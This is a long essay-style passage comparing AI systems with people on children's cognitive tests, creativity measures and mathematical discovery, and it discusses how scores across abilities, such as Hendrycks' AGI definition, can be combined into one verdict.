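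### Children as experimenters

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, thinks comparisons like Kosinski's focus on the wrong ability. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) argues that language models, like writing or libraries, are very good at passing on what people have already discovered, whereas young children find things out for themselves.

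In one experiment, participants had to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. People associate the ruler with the compass, but the teapot is more useful because its round base can be traced. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object in about 85% of such problems. The language models ranged from under 10% to about 75%, although most did well when they only had to say which objects belong together.

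Gopnik's group also uses a "blicket detector", a box that lights up when someone puts certain blocks on it. Some boxes need only one of these blocks, while others need two together. Four-year-olds can work out which kind of box they have from a few trials and apply this to new blocks. Language models did poorly at inferring the rule from written descriptions of the evidence.

These findings are a warning that a system can know a great deal and still be bad at discovering things, but they do not show that language models are incapable of discovery. The best model was only about ten points behind the children on the object problems, and the models read descriptions while the children watched animations. All the models date from 2023 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover the rules of an unfamiliar game by trial and error, suggest that the gap has narrowed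 considerably, at least in small worlds with fixed rules.

### Learning from a child's experience

Turing proposed the "child machine" as a way to build an intelligent machine, not as a test. He thought programming an adult mind directly would be an enormous job, so he suggested simulating a child's mind and educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, a fairly simple program might be enough, and teaching it might take about as much work as raising a human child.

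Researchers still disagree about how much ability a machine modelled on a child should start with. Brooks thinks they would make faster progress by building in some abilities that humans evolved, such as seeing an object as the same colour when the light changes. *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project* recommends modelling a child of two to five instead of a newborn. Such a child can already talk, handle objects and ask for help, and can still learn almost any culture.

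Large language models fit Turing's description in one respect, since they begin with a general learning procedure and almost no knowledge, but they learn from far more words than a child does. A child hears perhaps several million words a year, or up to about 100 million by the early teens. Developers train large models on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026), and even one trillion is 10,000 times the child's total. If intelligence is the efficient learning of new skills, as Chollet proposes, this difference seems to count seriously against the models.

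The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, is a competition that tests how much a model can learn from an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. Entrants train on fewer than 100 million words in one track and fewer than 10 million in another. One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and a model gets a point if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. After the first round, the organisers reported that the best entries had outperformed models trained on trillions of words.

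*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 BabyLM contest ranked systems separately for performance on language tasks and for similarity to people. In the 10-million-word track, the winner on language tasks learned by filling in hidden words and adjusted which words to hide as training went on. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the 2026 contest, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

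BabyLM is good evidence that a machine can learn a lot of grammar without trillions of words, but weaker evidence that machines can learn as children do. The rules let a model go through its text ten times, which can mean processing nearly a billion words, and set no limit on computing power. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) notes that only 39% of the first contest's training text was of a kind a child might plausibly encounter, and the rest included Wikipedia. Judging pairs of sentences also does not require the general knowledge or conversational ability that large models get from training on much more text.

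Counting words also leaves out most of a child's experience. Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument with a calculation in 2024. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and he assumed that each carries 10 bytes a second. The total is

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 10^15 bytes

LeCun estimated that a large language model's training text contains 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. By this count, the child has taken in about 50 times as much data as the model. He concluded that text alone would not produce human-level intelligence and that machines need to learn from something like sight.

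The result depends heavily on the assumed rate per fibre. In later talks, LeCun assumed one byte a second, which lowers the child's total to about 10^14 bytes. He also compared it with a larger body of training text, roughly equal to that total, so the child's lead almost disappeared even though he was making the same argument.

A more basic objection is that most of what reaches the eye is repetitive. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives over a hundred million bytes, even at the lower rate, and learns little from them. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because a system can learn by predicting one part of its input from another only if the parts are related. He may be right, but then a byte of vision and a byte of text are not equal amounts of experience, and the calculation treats them as equal.

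Children born blind learn to talk and reason without any of this visual data, so intelligence does not require 10^15 bytes of vision. Turing made a similar point in 1950 when he wrote that his child machine would not necessarily need eyes. His example was Helen Keller, who was educated without sight or hearing after losing both at 19 months. Blind children still have touch, sound, movement and people who answer them, so their example does not show that text is enough.

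Children learn from far fewer words than large language models do, but they may receive as much raw data, or more, through their senses. Neither measure of experience includes what children inherit through evolution or their ability to choose what to look at and ask about.

### What children's tests are good for

A machine can do well on questions meant for a nine-year-old, fail at something a toddler can do, and have learned in a way that no child could, so no single age describes it. Calling it "as clever as a four-year-old" is misleading because it suggests that the machine can do everything a four-year-old can, and that it can't do what four-year-olds find too hard.

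Children's tests can still be useful without assigning the machine an age. Ohlsson and colleagues chose a children's IQ test partly because few other tests had been tried on so many people so carefully, and partly because they expected it to expose what AI systems of the time lacked. As they expected, it exposed a weakness in ConceptNet, which contained many facts but was poor at combining them into an explanation. Children's tests are well suited to finding such weaknesses because they cover abilities that adults take for granted, such as following a line with the eyes, which an exam for lawyers would not check.

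BabyVision has since helped researchers separate different causes of failure. *ResVision* (2026) describes a method that changes how images are resized for a model and how the model inspects their details. Averaged over four models, it changed the BabyVision scores as follows:

| Type of puzzle | Models alone | With ResVision |
|---|---|---|
| Telling similar details apart | 42% | 78% |
| Recognising patterns | 64% | 90% |
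| Understanding space | 40% | 68% |
| Following lines and paths | 40% | 51% |

Much of the models' difficulty with small details apparently came from how they received and inspected the images, since they did far better once that changed. They improved much less at following lines, so the cause of that weakness probably lies elsewhere. Psychologists can check a child's eyesight before a test, so they do not usually have to consider whether difficulty seeing the images caused a low score. A machine's low score on a children's test shows where to look for a problem, but a further experiment of this kind is needed to find out whether the missing ability is the one the test was designed to measure.

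## Comparing machines with people on creative work

Gopnik complained that language models pass on what people have already discovered. Creative work tests this more directly than other measures, since nobody can succeed at it just by repeating what they have read. Psychologists usually define creativity as novelty with value, meaning that an idea has to be original and also useful, beautiful, true, funny or good in some other way. Value is part of the definition because novelty is easy to produce without it. A program that prints random letters will soon produce a page that is new but not worth reading.

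In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden separated two senses of "original": new to the person who has the idea, and new in history. A schoolgirl who works out for herself that there is no largest prime number has had an original idea in the first sense, although Euclid knew it about 2,300 years ago. The first sense is hard to apply to a language model, because it is difficult to check whether the idea was already in its training text.

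Boden also described three ways of reaching a new idea. The first is to combine familiar ideas, as a poet does in comparing a marriage to a shipwreck. The second is to explore an established set of rules and find something nobody had noticed, such as a new chess opening. The third is to transform the rules, as mathematicians did when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found new kinds of geometry. Very few people ever do the third, so a machine could be as creative as nearly everybody without doing it.

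### Bricks and unrelated words

Short psychological tests of creativity usually measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas from one starting point. In the alternative uses task, people list uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Scorers count how many ideas each person lists, how many different kinds there are, and how many of the ideas are rare. The Torrance tests, which Ellis Paul Torrance first published in 1966, ask similar questions and add drawing tasks, such as turning a few lines into a picture.

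Counting ideas makes sense for people, who find it hard to think of thirty uses for a brick, but it shows very little about a language model, which can list hundreds. In *The Originality of Machines*, Guzik, Byrge and Gilde (2023) had the publisher of the Torrance tests score GPT-4's answers to the verbal tasks. GPT-4 ranked in the top 1% for the number of ideas and, more interestingly, for originality.

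In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, Koivisto and Grassini (2023) asked 256 people and three chatbots for unusual uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, partly because many people gave some weak answers. The best human answers generally matched or beat the chatbots' best.

The divergent association task does away with human scorers. People name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible, and a program compares them using a table that represents every word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a collection of creativity tests for language models, scores the task as one minus the average similarity of all the pairs. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100:

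score = 100 × (1 − average similarity)

Suppose someone names only three words, "cat", "dog" and "volcano". If the similarities are 0.80 for cat and dog, 0.15 for cat and volcano, and 0.10 for dog and volcano, the average is 0.35 and the score is 65. Replacing "dog" with "treaty" might change the similarities to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10, which would lower the average to 0.10 and raise the score to 90.

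Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people on this task. In a much larger study, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2026) compared several models with 100,000 people. GPT-4 beat the human average, but even at its best setting it outscored only about 72% of people. The more creative half of the participants averaged higher than any model tested, and the top 10% averaged higher still. Both studies gave GPT-4 the same task, but they compared it with different people and used different settings for how it chose its words. Chen and Ding got the 96% result by making GPT-4 always take the most probable next word.

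Later work with newer models has found much the same pattern. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models Peaked?*, tested 14 models and found no improvement over the previous 18 to 24 months. All of them beat the average person on the alternative uses task, but only 0.28% of their answers reached the level of the top 10% of human answers. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) scored chains of associations from a given word and found no significant difference between 20 leading models and ordinary people. The best person scored 0.8501 and the best model 0.8251, though top scores depend on how many people and models take part.

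Scores on the divergent association task may not mean the same thing for models as for people. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) compares current models on the task with two programs that have no creative ability. One picks random words from a dictionary, and the other picks words to exploit the scoring method. Both beat the models. This seems a serious problem for the task as a test of machines, because it rewards novelty and ignores value. The task works better for people because they can't pick words at random from the whole dictionary. They have to search their memories, and those who search more widely also tend to do better on other creativity tests.

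Published comparisons of people and models on divergent thinking contradict one another. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes this mainly to differences in method. Its experiment separates more creative people from less creative ones, which seems sensible because models in the larger studies tend to beat the average person but lose to the best.

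### Poems that readers preferred

Poems and stories have to be good as well as unusual, so they are closer to what most people mean by creative work, but they also need judges. For *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. They then asked ChatGPT 3.5 for poems in each poet's style and kept the first five, good or bad.

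In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, half by a machine, and guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The five poems that readers least often thought were human were all by real poets. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the poems and generally preferred the machine's. Readers gave a poem lower ratings when told it was by a machine, whether or not a machine had written it.

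Most of the participants seldom read poetry. Porter and Machery suggest that they liked the machine's poems because these were easy to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. If so, the result shows that ChatGPT 3.5 could write verse that casual readers enjoy on first reading. That is a real achievement, but it is not evidence that the model wrote as well as T. S. Eliot.

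Experts reached a very different verdict on stories. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Art or Artifice?*, took 12 stories from The New Yorker, summarised each plot in a sentence and had three language models write their own versions. Ten people with professional experience of creative writing judged all 48 stories on 14 yes-or-no questions adapted from Torrance's categories, such as whether the ending feels earned and whether the story avoids cliché. The shares of the questions that the stories passed were:

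| Writer | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| New Yorker authors | 84.7% |
| Claude 1.3 | 30.0% |
| GPT-4 | 27.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7% |

The experts agreed only moderately on individual questions, but that doesn't explain such a wide gap. The age of the models matters more, and a newer experiment shows how quickly such a verdict can change. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and several models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors. Readers then chose between passages without knowing who had written them.

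When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writers' work. The odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower numbers favour people. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on individual authors' complete works, and the experts' preference reversed, with an odds ratio of 1.87. Lay readers also preferred the trained model's work.

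This result rules out the simple view that laypeople like machine writing and experts don't. It is weaker evidence about originality, because the task was to imitate an author. A passage that reads exactly like a known author can be excellent writing and still contain little that is historically new. A 450-word passage also doesn't show whether a model could keep a novel interesting.

### Why the judges disagree

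Divergent association tests measure novelty but not value, so a list of random words scores well. Lay readers mostly judge value, and in an experiment they do so quickly, by how much they enjoy a first reading. They can recognise originality only by comparison with what they have read. A metaphor that delights someone who rarely reads poetry may be familiar to a magazine editor. An expert's judgement of originality is therefore closer to Boden's "new in history", while a lay reader's is closer to "new to me".

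The experts aren't automatically right. Their idea of a good ending comes from a particular literary tradition, and plenty of successful novels would do badly by its standards. A greeting card company has good reason to trust the lay readers. But a claim that machines write "as well as human authors" suggests that they match the authors people admire, and readers who hardly know those authors' work can't confirm it.

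### Better stories, fewer kinds of story

All of these judges look at one piece of work at a time, so they miss patterns that appear only across many pieces. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. One group worked alone, another could get one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could get up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories.

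In a study by Doshi and Hauser, writers who had up to five AI-generated ideas available produced stories that readers rated 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful than stories by people working alone. "Useful" included suiting the audience and being fit to publish. The less creative writers gained most. Doshi and Hauser had identified them beforehand with the divergent association task, so the task appears to measure something about people. But the stories written with AI ideas available were also more similar to one another.

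Each of these writers had a good reason to accept help, but together they produced a narrower collection. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off. The experiment can't show how large the loss would be elsewhere, because all its participants got ideas from the same model on three set topics. Real writers might use different models or argue with the suggestions.

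Switching models may not help much, however. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers were built around either "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had found similar repetition in GPT-4's lists of unrelated words, where "microscope" appeared in 70% of the lists and "elephant" in 60%. A single list with both words looks imaginative, so the repetition is noticeable only across many lists.

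A model asked for a metaphor a thousand times would probably repeat itself more than a thousand different people would repeat one another. It can therefore match a typical person one answer at a time and still be a poor replacement for a thousand people. This matters for claims about human equivalence because companies run the same model for millions of users.

### Move 37

The best-known argument about machine originality concerns one move in a game of Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. Its 37th move in the second game put a stone where no professional would normally have played. *What AlphaGo's sly move says about machine creativity*, in the Daily Herald, reports that one commentator thought the move was a mistake. Lee left the room, took almost 16 minutes to reply after he came back, and went on to lose the game.

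Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, compared the move to those of the chess champion Bobby Fischer, which could look foolish until they won the game. "If that's not creative, then what is?" he asked. He argued that human creativity also comes from a massive search in the brain, even if it feels like magic. Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist and author, disagreed. He called the match another overhyped demonstration and attributed the machine's actions to its builders' clever programming.

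Domingos was mainly judging the move itself, while Kaplan was judging how AlphaGo produced it. The move was new and good, so it easily meets the usual definition of a creative product. Most accounts say AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, although Canaan and colleagues put the estimate at close to one in ten million. They report the same estimate for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which he won, so the person and the machine were equal on rarity alone.

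Mind Matters' *Why AI Appears To Create Things* (2019) develops Kaplan's side of the argument, arguing that AlphaGo selected move 37 the same way it selected every dull move, and so showed no more creative insight with that move than with the others. On this view, our surprise shows only that people can't predict complex programs, and the creative initiative belongs to the team that had the program learn by playing itself.

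The point about surprise is correct, because a broken program can surprise people too. The rest is less convincing. A person's best ideas presumably come from the same brain as their dull ones, and nobody concludes that the best ones aren't creative. The DeepMind team designed the learning method, but none of them could have found the move. David Silver, who led the project, told MIT Technology Review that the move had surprised them too. AlphaGo had first learned from human games, in which such a move was very unlikely. It chose the move because its own search and practice showed that it would work, and to that extent it had gone beyond what people taught it.

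In Boden's terms, AlphaGo's play was exploration. Marcus du Sautoy, a mathematician who has written about machine creativity, described it that way, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Move 37*, which adds that AlphaGo did not change the rules of Go. The philosopher Marta Halina identified a more important limit in *Creativity and AI* (2020). She concluded that AlphaGo had a capacity for creativity but, unlike animals that solve problems creatively, could not use it in many different domains. A crow that bends a wire to reach food, for example, can solve other problems too.

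The product alone justifies calling the move creative. But calling the machine as creative as a person implies a prediction about what it will do on other problems, and that depends on the process behind the move, including how widely that process works.

### Mathematics with and without readers

Mathematical work can be judged partly without relying on taste, because a proof is either valid or invalid. Mathematicians can also write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. New proofs by machines therefore look like the best available evidence that a machine can be original, and there have been a great many since the summer of 2026.

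On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%.

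Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair a proof and one only to correct an old citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to turn up.

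Nobody appears to have checked the whole collection since. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable, and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) supports his caution. It reports that OSVerify, an AI tool for checking proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived.

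A Lean proof doesn't remove every doubt either. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but that statement may differ from the one mathematicians care about. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the typed statements matched the original problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports a different kind of mismatch in an earlier proof by the same model, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the argument in the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but not the one in the paper.

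**How new the ideas are.** A valid proof of an open problem is a new result, but it may rely on existing ideas. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on problems that it said had seen no progress for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

One result from October concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the important zeros have a real part of 1/2. The model's 199-page proof, which has a Lean version, excludes zeros with a real part above 7/8. Before that, mathematicians could rule out only a thin sliver that narrows as the imaginary part grows. Leech and colleagues quote one commentator who saw "nothing much" original in the proof, and they note that the paper describes its contribution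 as making two existing methods compatible. They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

Both reactions can be right if the proof is creative by combination. Every specialist had access to the two methods, but none had put them together in this way, which is a reason not to dismiss the proof as "merely combining" them. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) has begun to separate new lemmas and constructions from established tools and new combinations of those tools, covering 38 of the 372 families. Xie doesn't certify the proofs, so an idea listed as new might still belong to a wrong argument.

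The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. Seven weeks later, Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, quoted the number theorist Dongryul Kim as saying that one of OpenAI's proofs simplified his work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood it. Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London, wants to know why an answer is right as well as what it is.

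A correct proof that nobody can follow is worth as much as any other if a proof's value lies only in the truth of its conclusion. If its value also lies in helping people understand mathematics, the proof is worth less until someone explains it. People therefore disagree about value in mathematics as they do in poetry, even though mathematics had seemed free of such disagreement.

In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and published the proof in Lean. Vedomosti describes the claim as still under assessment, though some Lean experts expressed full confidence in it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), another summary of the same article, says researchers had already verified the proof. If the proof holds, it will be hard to find a more valuable new result. Caraiani nevertheless called it largely a victory for human mathematics,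 since it depends on structures that people had built. Human mathematicians depend on those structures too, so this alone isn't a reason to deny the machine credit. It is harder to say how much of the work was Alpöge's.

In February 2026, Lauren Williams of Harvard asked in Scientific American how anyone could tell the human contribution from the machine's in some entries to First Proof, a set of research questions that she and other mathematicians had set for AI systems. Those entries came out of week-long conversations between people and the AI systems. Choosing a good question is also part of the creative work. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI could have thought of some of the more specialised October problems, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. If they are right, the model deserves more credit for originality than it would for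 the proofs alone.

### One poem or the best of a thousand

A comparison of creative work needs a unit on each side. One person's work might stand against a single output from a machine, against the best of thousands, or against everything the machine produces. The studies above made different choices, usually without much discussion:

| Comparison | Human side | Machine side |
|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery's poems | Published work by ten established poets | The first five poems in each style |
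| New Yorker stories | Stories that the magazine's editors had accepted | One story per plot from each model |
| Metaphors about time | None | 50 answers from each of 25 models |
| OpenAI's October mathematics | Whatever mathematicians had left unsolved | Results that OpenAI selected for release |

Selection can make two equal writers look very unequal. Suppose a person and a machine write poems whose quality varies in exactly the same way. If each submits one poem, each wins half the time. If the machine writes *n* poems and an editor submits only the best, the machine wins with probability

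n / (n + 1)

because the best of all *n* + 1 poems is equally likely to be any one of them. With nine poems the machine wins 90% of the time, and with 999 it wins 99.9%, without being any better at writing poems. The editor, on the other hand, has done something valuable. Recognising the best of 999 poems takes skill, and if a person does it, part of the credit for the result is theirs. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* acknowledges this kind of help, explaining that for some of the First Proof problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, which people had chosen.

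The New Yorker comparison has the opposite bias. The human writers had revised their stories, and an editor had chosen them from a large pile of submissions, while the models had one attempt each. A fairer comparison might allow the models many drafts and an editor too, or use the human writers' first drafts.

In mathematics, the number of failures matters as much as the number of successes. When OpenAI said that its ten August results had cost under $2,000 each, Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that it hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. For the October results, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 families amount to roughly 9%, and the claimed full solutions alone to about 6%. If the other attempts used as much computing as the successful ones, including them raises the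 total for each published family from about three hours of ChatGPT Pro to about 32.

Even this rate is uncertain. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts are the results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, so the model may have solved other problems that the company left out. Sutherland wants OpenAI to release the unsolved problems too, which would let outsiders see where the model fails.

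Mathematicians publish the problems they solve and seldom the ones they gave up on, so there is no human success rate to compare with the model's 9%. A mathematician would be delighted to solve one famous problem in a career, and no one could seriously attempt 4,000. If the proofs hold up, the model's best work may already surpass the best work of nearly everyone's career, but it usually fails on a randomly chosen open problem, as a person would.

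The right unit of comparison depends on what someone wants to know. Someone who wants one poem for a wedding should compare single poems, counting the time spent choosing among drafts for both the person and the machine. A publisher worried about next year's books should compare the whole output of many people using the same few models with that of an equal number of people working without them. A historian of mathematics can reasonably look only at the best results, as historians do with people.

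## Whether many abilities can be reduced to one verdict

Games, childhood abilities and creative work can give three different answers about the same machine, so anyone who wants a single answer has to combine them. Suppose researchers test two imaginary systems and set 100 as the human level on each yardstick. System A scores 100 on games, 20 on childhood abilities and 60 on creative work, while system B scores 60 on all three. Which one is closer to human-level intelligence depends on the method of combining the scores:

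| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 60 |
| Arithmetic mean, games counted twice | 70 | 60 |
| Arithmetic mean, childhood abilities counted twice | 50 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 49 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 20 | 60 |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product, and it is lower than the arithmetic mean whenever the scores differ.

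Each method suits some purpose. Someone who wants a chess opponent can ignore A's other scores. A family that wants a machine to mind a toddler should look at the lowest score, because skill at chess won't help if A can't tell that the child has swallowed a coin.

The choice of reference population also affects the average. Suppose the researchers switch from professionals to champions as the standard for games, which halves both systems' scores there. The arithmetic means were tied, but now B leads by 50 to 43. Both geometric means fall by about a fifth, so B's proportional lead is unchanged.

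### Why people's scores can be added up

Psychologists combine scores too, and IQ is a useful number even though it comes from very different tasks. The total is useful because human abilities are correlated, a pattern that Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calls the positive manifold. How far this justifies a total depends on how strong the correlations are. If *k* tests all measure one shared ability equally well, and each pair correlates at *r*, the share of the variation in people's totals that comes from the shared ability is

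k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.4, the share is 87%. With a correlation of 0.1 it is 53%, and with no correlation it is zero, so the total would not measure any common ability. Human test scores correlate well enough that we can infer a good deal about the separate scores from the total, and few people have a profile like system A's.

Using the same total to compare people with machines requires measurement invariance, the condition that equal scores mean equal ability in both groups. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for tests designed specifically for AI, treats invariance as necessary for any valid comparison between populations. The usual check starts from a simple model of each test:

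score = starting point + loading × ability + error

The loading is the number of points each extra unit of ability adds. Researchers estimate the terms separately for each group. The strong form of invariance requires all the terms to match across groups, and a weaker form requires only the loadings to.

Vocabulary shows how invariance might fail. People learn many words by inferring their meanings from context, so a large vocabulary is some evidence of good reasoning. But a language model can have an enormous vocabulary because it was trained on so much text, even if it reasons poorly.

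Several direct checks have used personality questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the factor loadings for models' answers differed substantially from those for people's answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers could look consistent by a standard statistic even though they lacked the human pattern of traits. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and sometimes suggested the opposite.

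Tests of ability are closer evidence than measures of attitudes, because an AI model can't pass a calculus exam by agreeing with everything. In the children's tests described earlier, some AI models were relatively good at fractions but weak at addition, an order of difficulty that the statistical model for children does not allow.

Models' scores on different abilities rise together to some extent. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies in which a variety of abilities were highly correlated with the computing power used in training. A total score may therefore rank language models against one another fairly well, but it may fail to rank them against people, because the models could all share a weakness that hardly any adult has. A test on which every model scores zero would not change their ranking, even though it would greatly change how they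 compare with people.

### Ten domains and a total

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a total anyway. They define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a "well-educated adult". Their list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification that psychologists built up over a century by finding which tests people tend to do well or badly on together. The researchers chose ten domains and gave each a tenth of the total:

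| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

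The framework describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand. To test memory storage, for example, a grader might ask the model to recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation. In the retrieval domain, both models earned four of the six points for producing ideas and words quickly, but none of the four for avoiding made-up facts.

GPT-5 earned 57% of the available points. This does not mean that it is more intelligent than 57% of people, or 57% as intelligent as one person. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models, so the table is a poor guide to current systems.

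Even with equal weights, the total score depends on how the researchers divide up the abilities. If they had treated memory storage and retrieval as one domain and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61%. Within the domains, transcribing speech is worth four points, as much as all the tests of inductive reasoning.

Leaving an ability out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues omitted six physical or sensory domains from a standard list of 16 because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory, but its formula gives half the total to sensorimotor ability. A machine that thought perfectly but could not move or handle anything would score 100% under the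 first scheme and 50% under the second. The difference matters in practice because robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to a finding cited by Margondai, Rader and colleagues in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes more generally that CHC theory fixes the list of human abilities but leaves the weights and the method of combining them to whoever applies it.

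Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights would be reasonable and that the total could mislead. For example, a system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores as well. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. That comparison is a good argument against their own method of adding up points, because an engine with nine perfect parts and no fuel pump would score 90% but produce no power.

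### Letting the weakest ability count for more

Fourati tries to fix this with a family of averages:

((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here *s₁* to *sₙ* are the scores, and *p* sets how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls further it approaches the lowest score. These four values are 60, 49, 39 and 20 for system A, and all 60 for system B.

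For GPT-5, Fourati reports an arithmetic mean of 58% (one point above the published total), a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of 0%. To avoid choosing one value of *p*, he averages the results for values from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

The 16% is an artifact of how the calculation handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, and the geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero. Fourati's calculation avoids this by replacing each zero with one millionth. If he had used one hundredth, the geometric mean would have been about 39%. Improving memory storage from 0% to 30% would add three points to the arithmetic mean but would raise the geometric mean from 16% to more than 50%.

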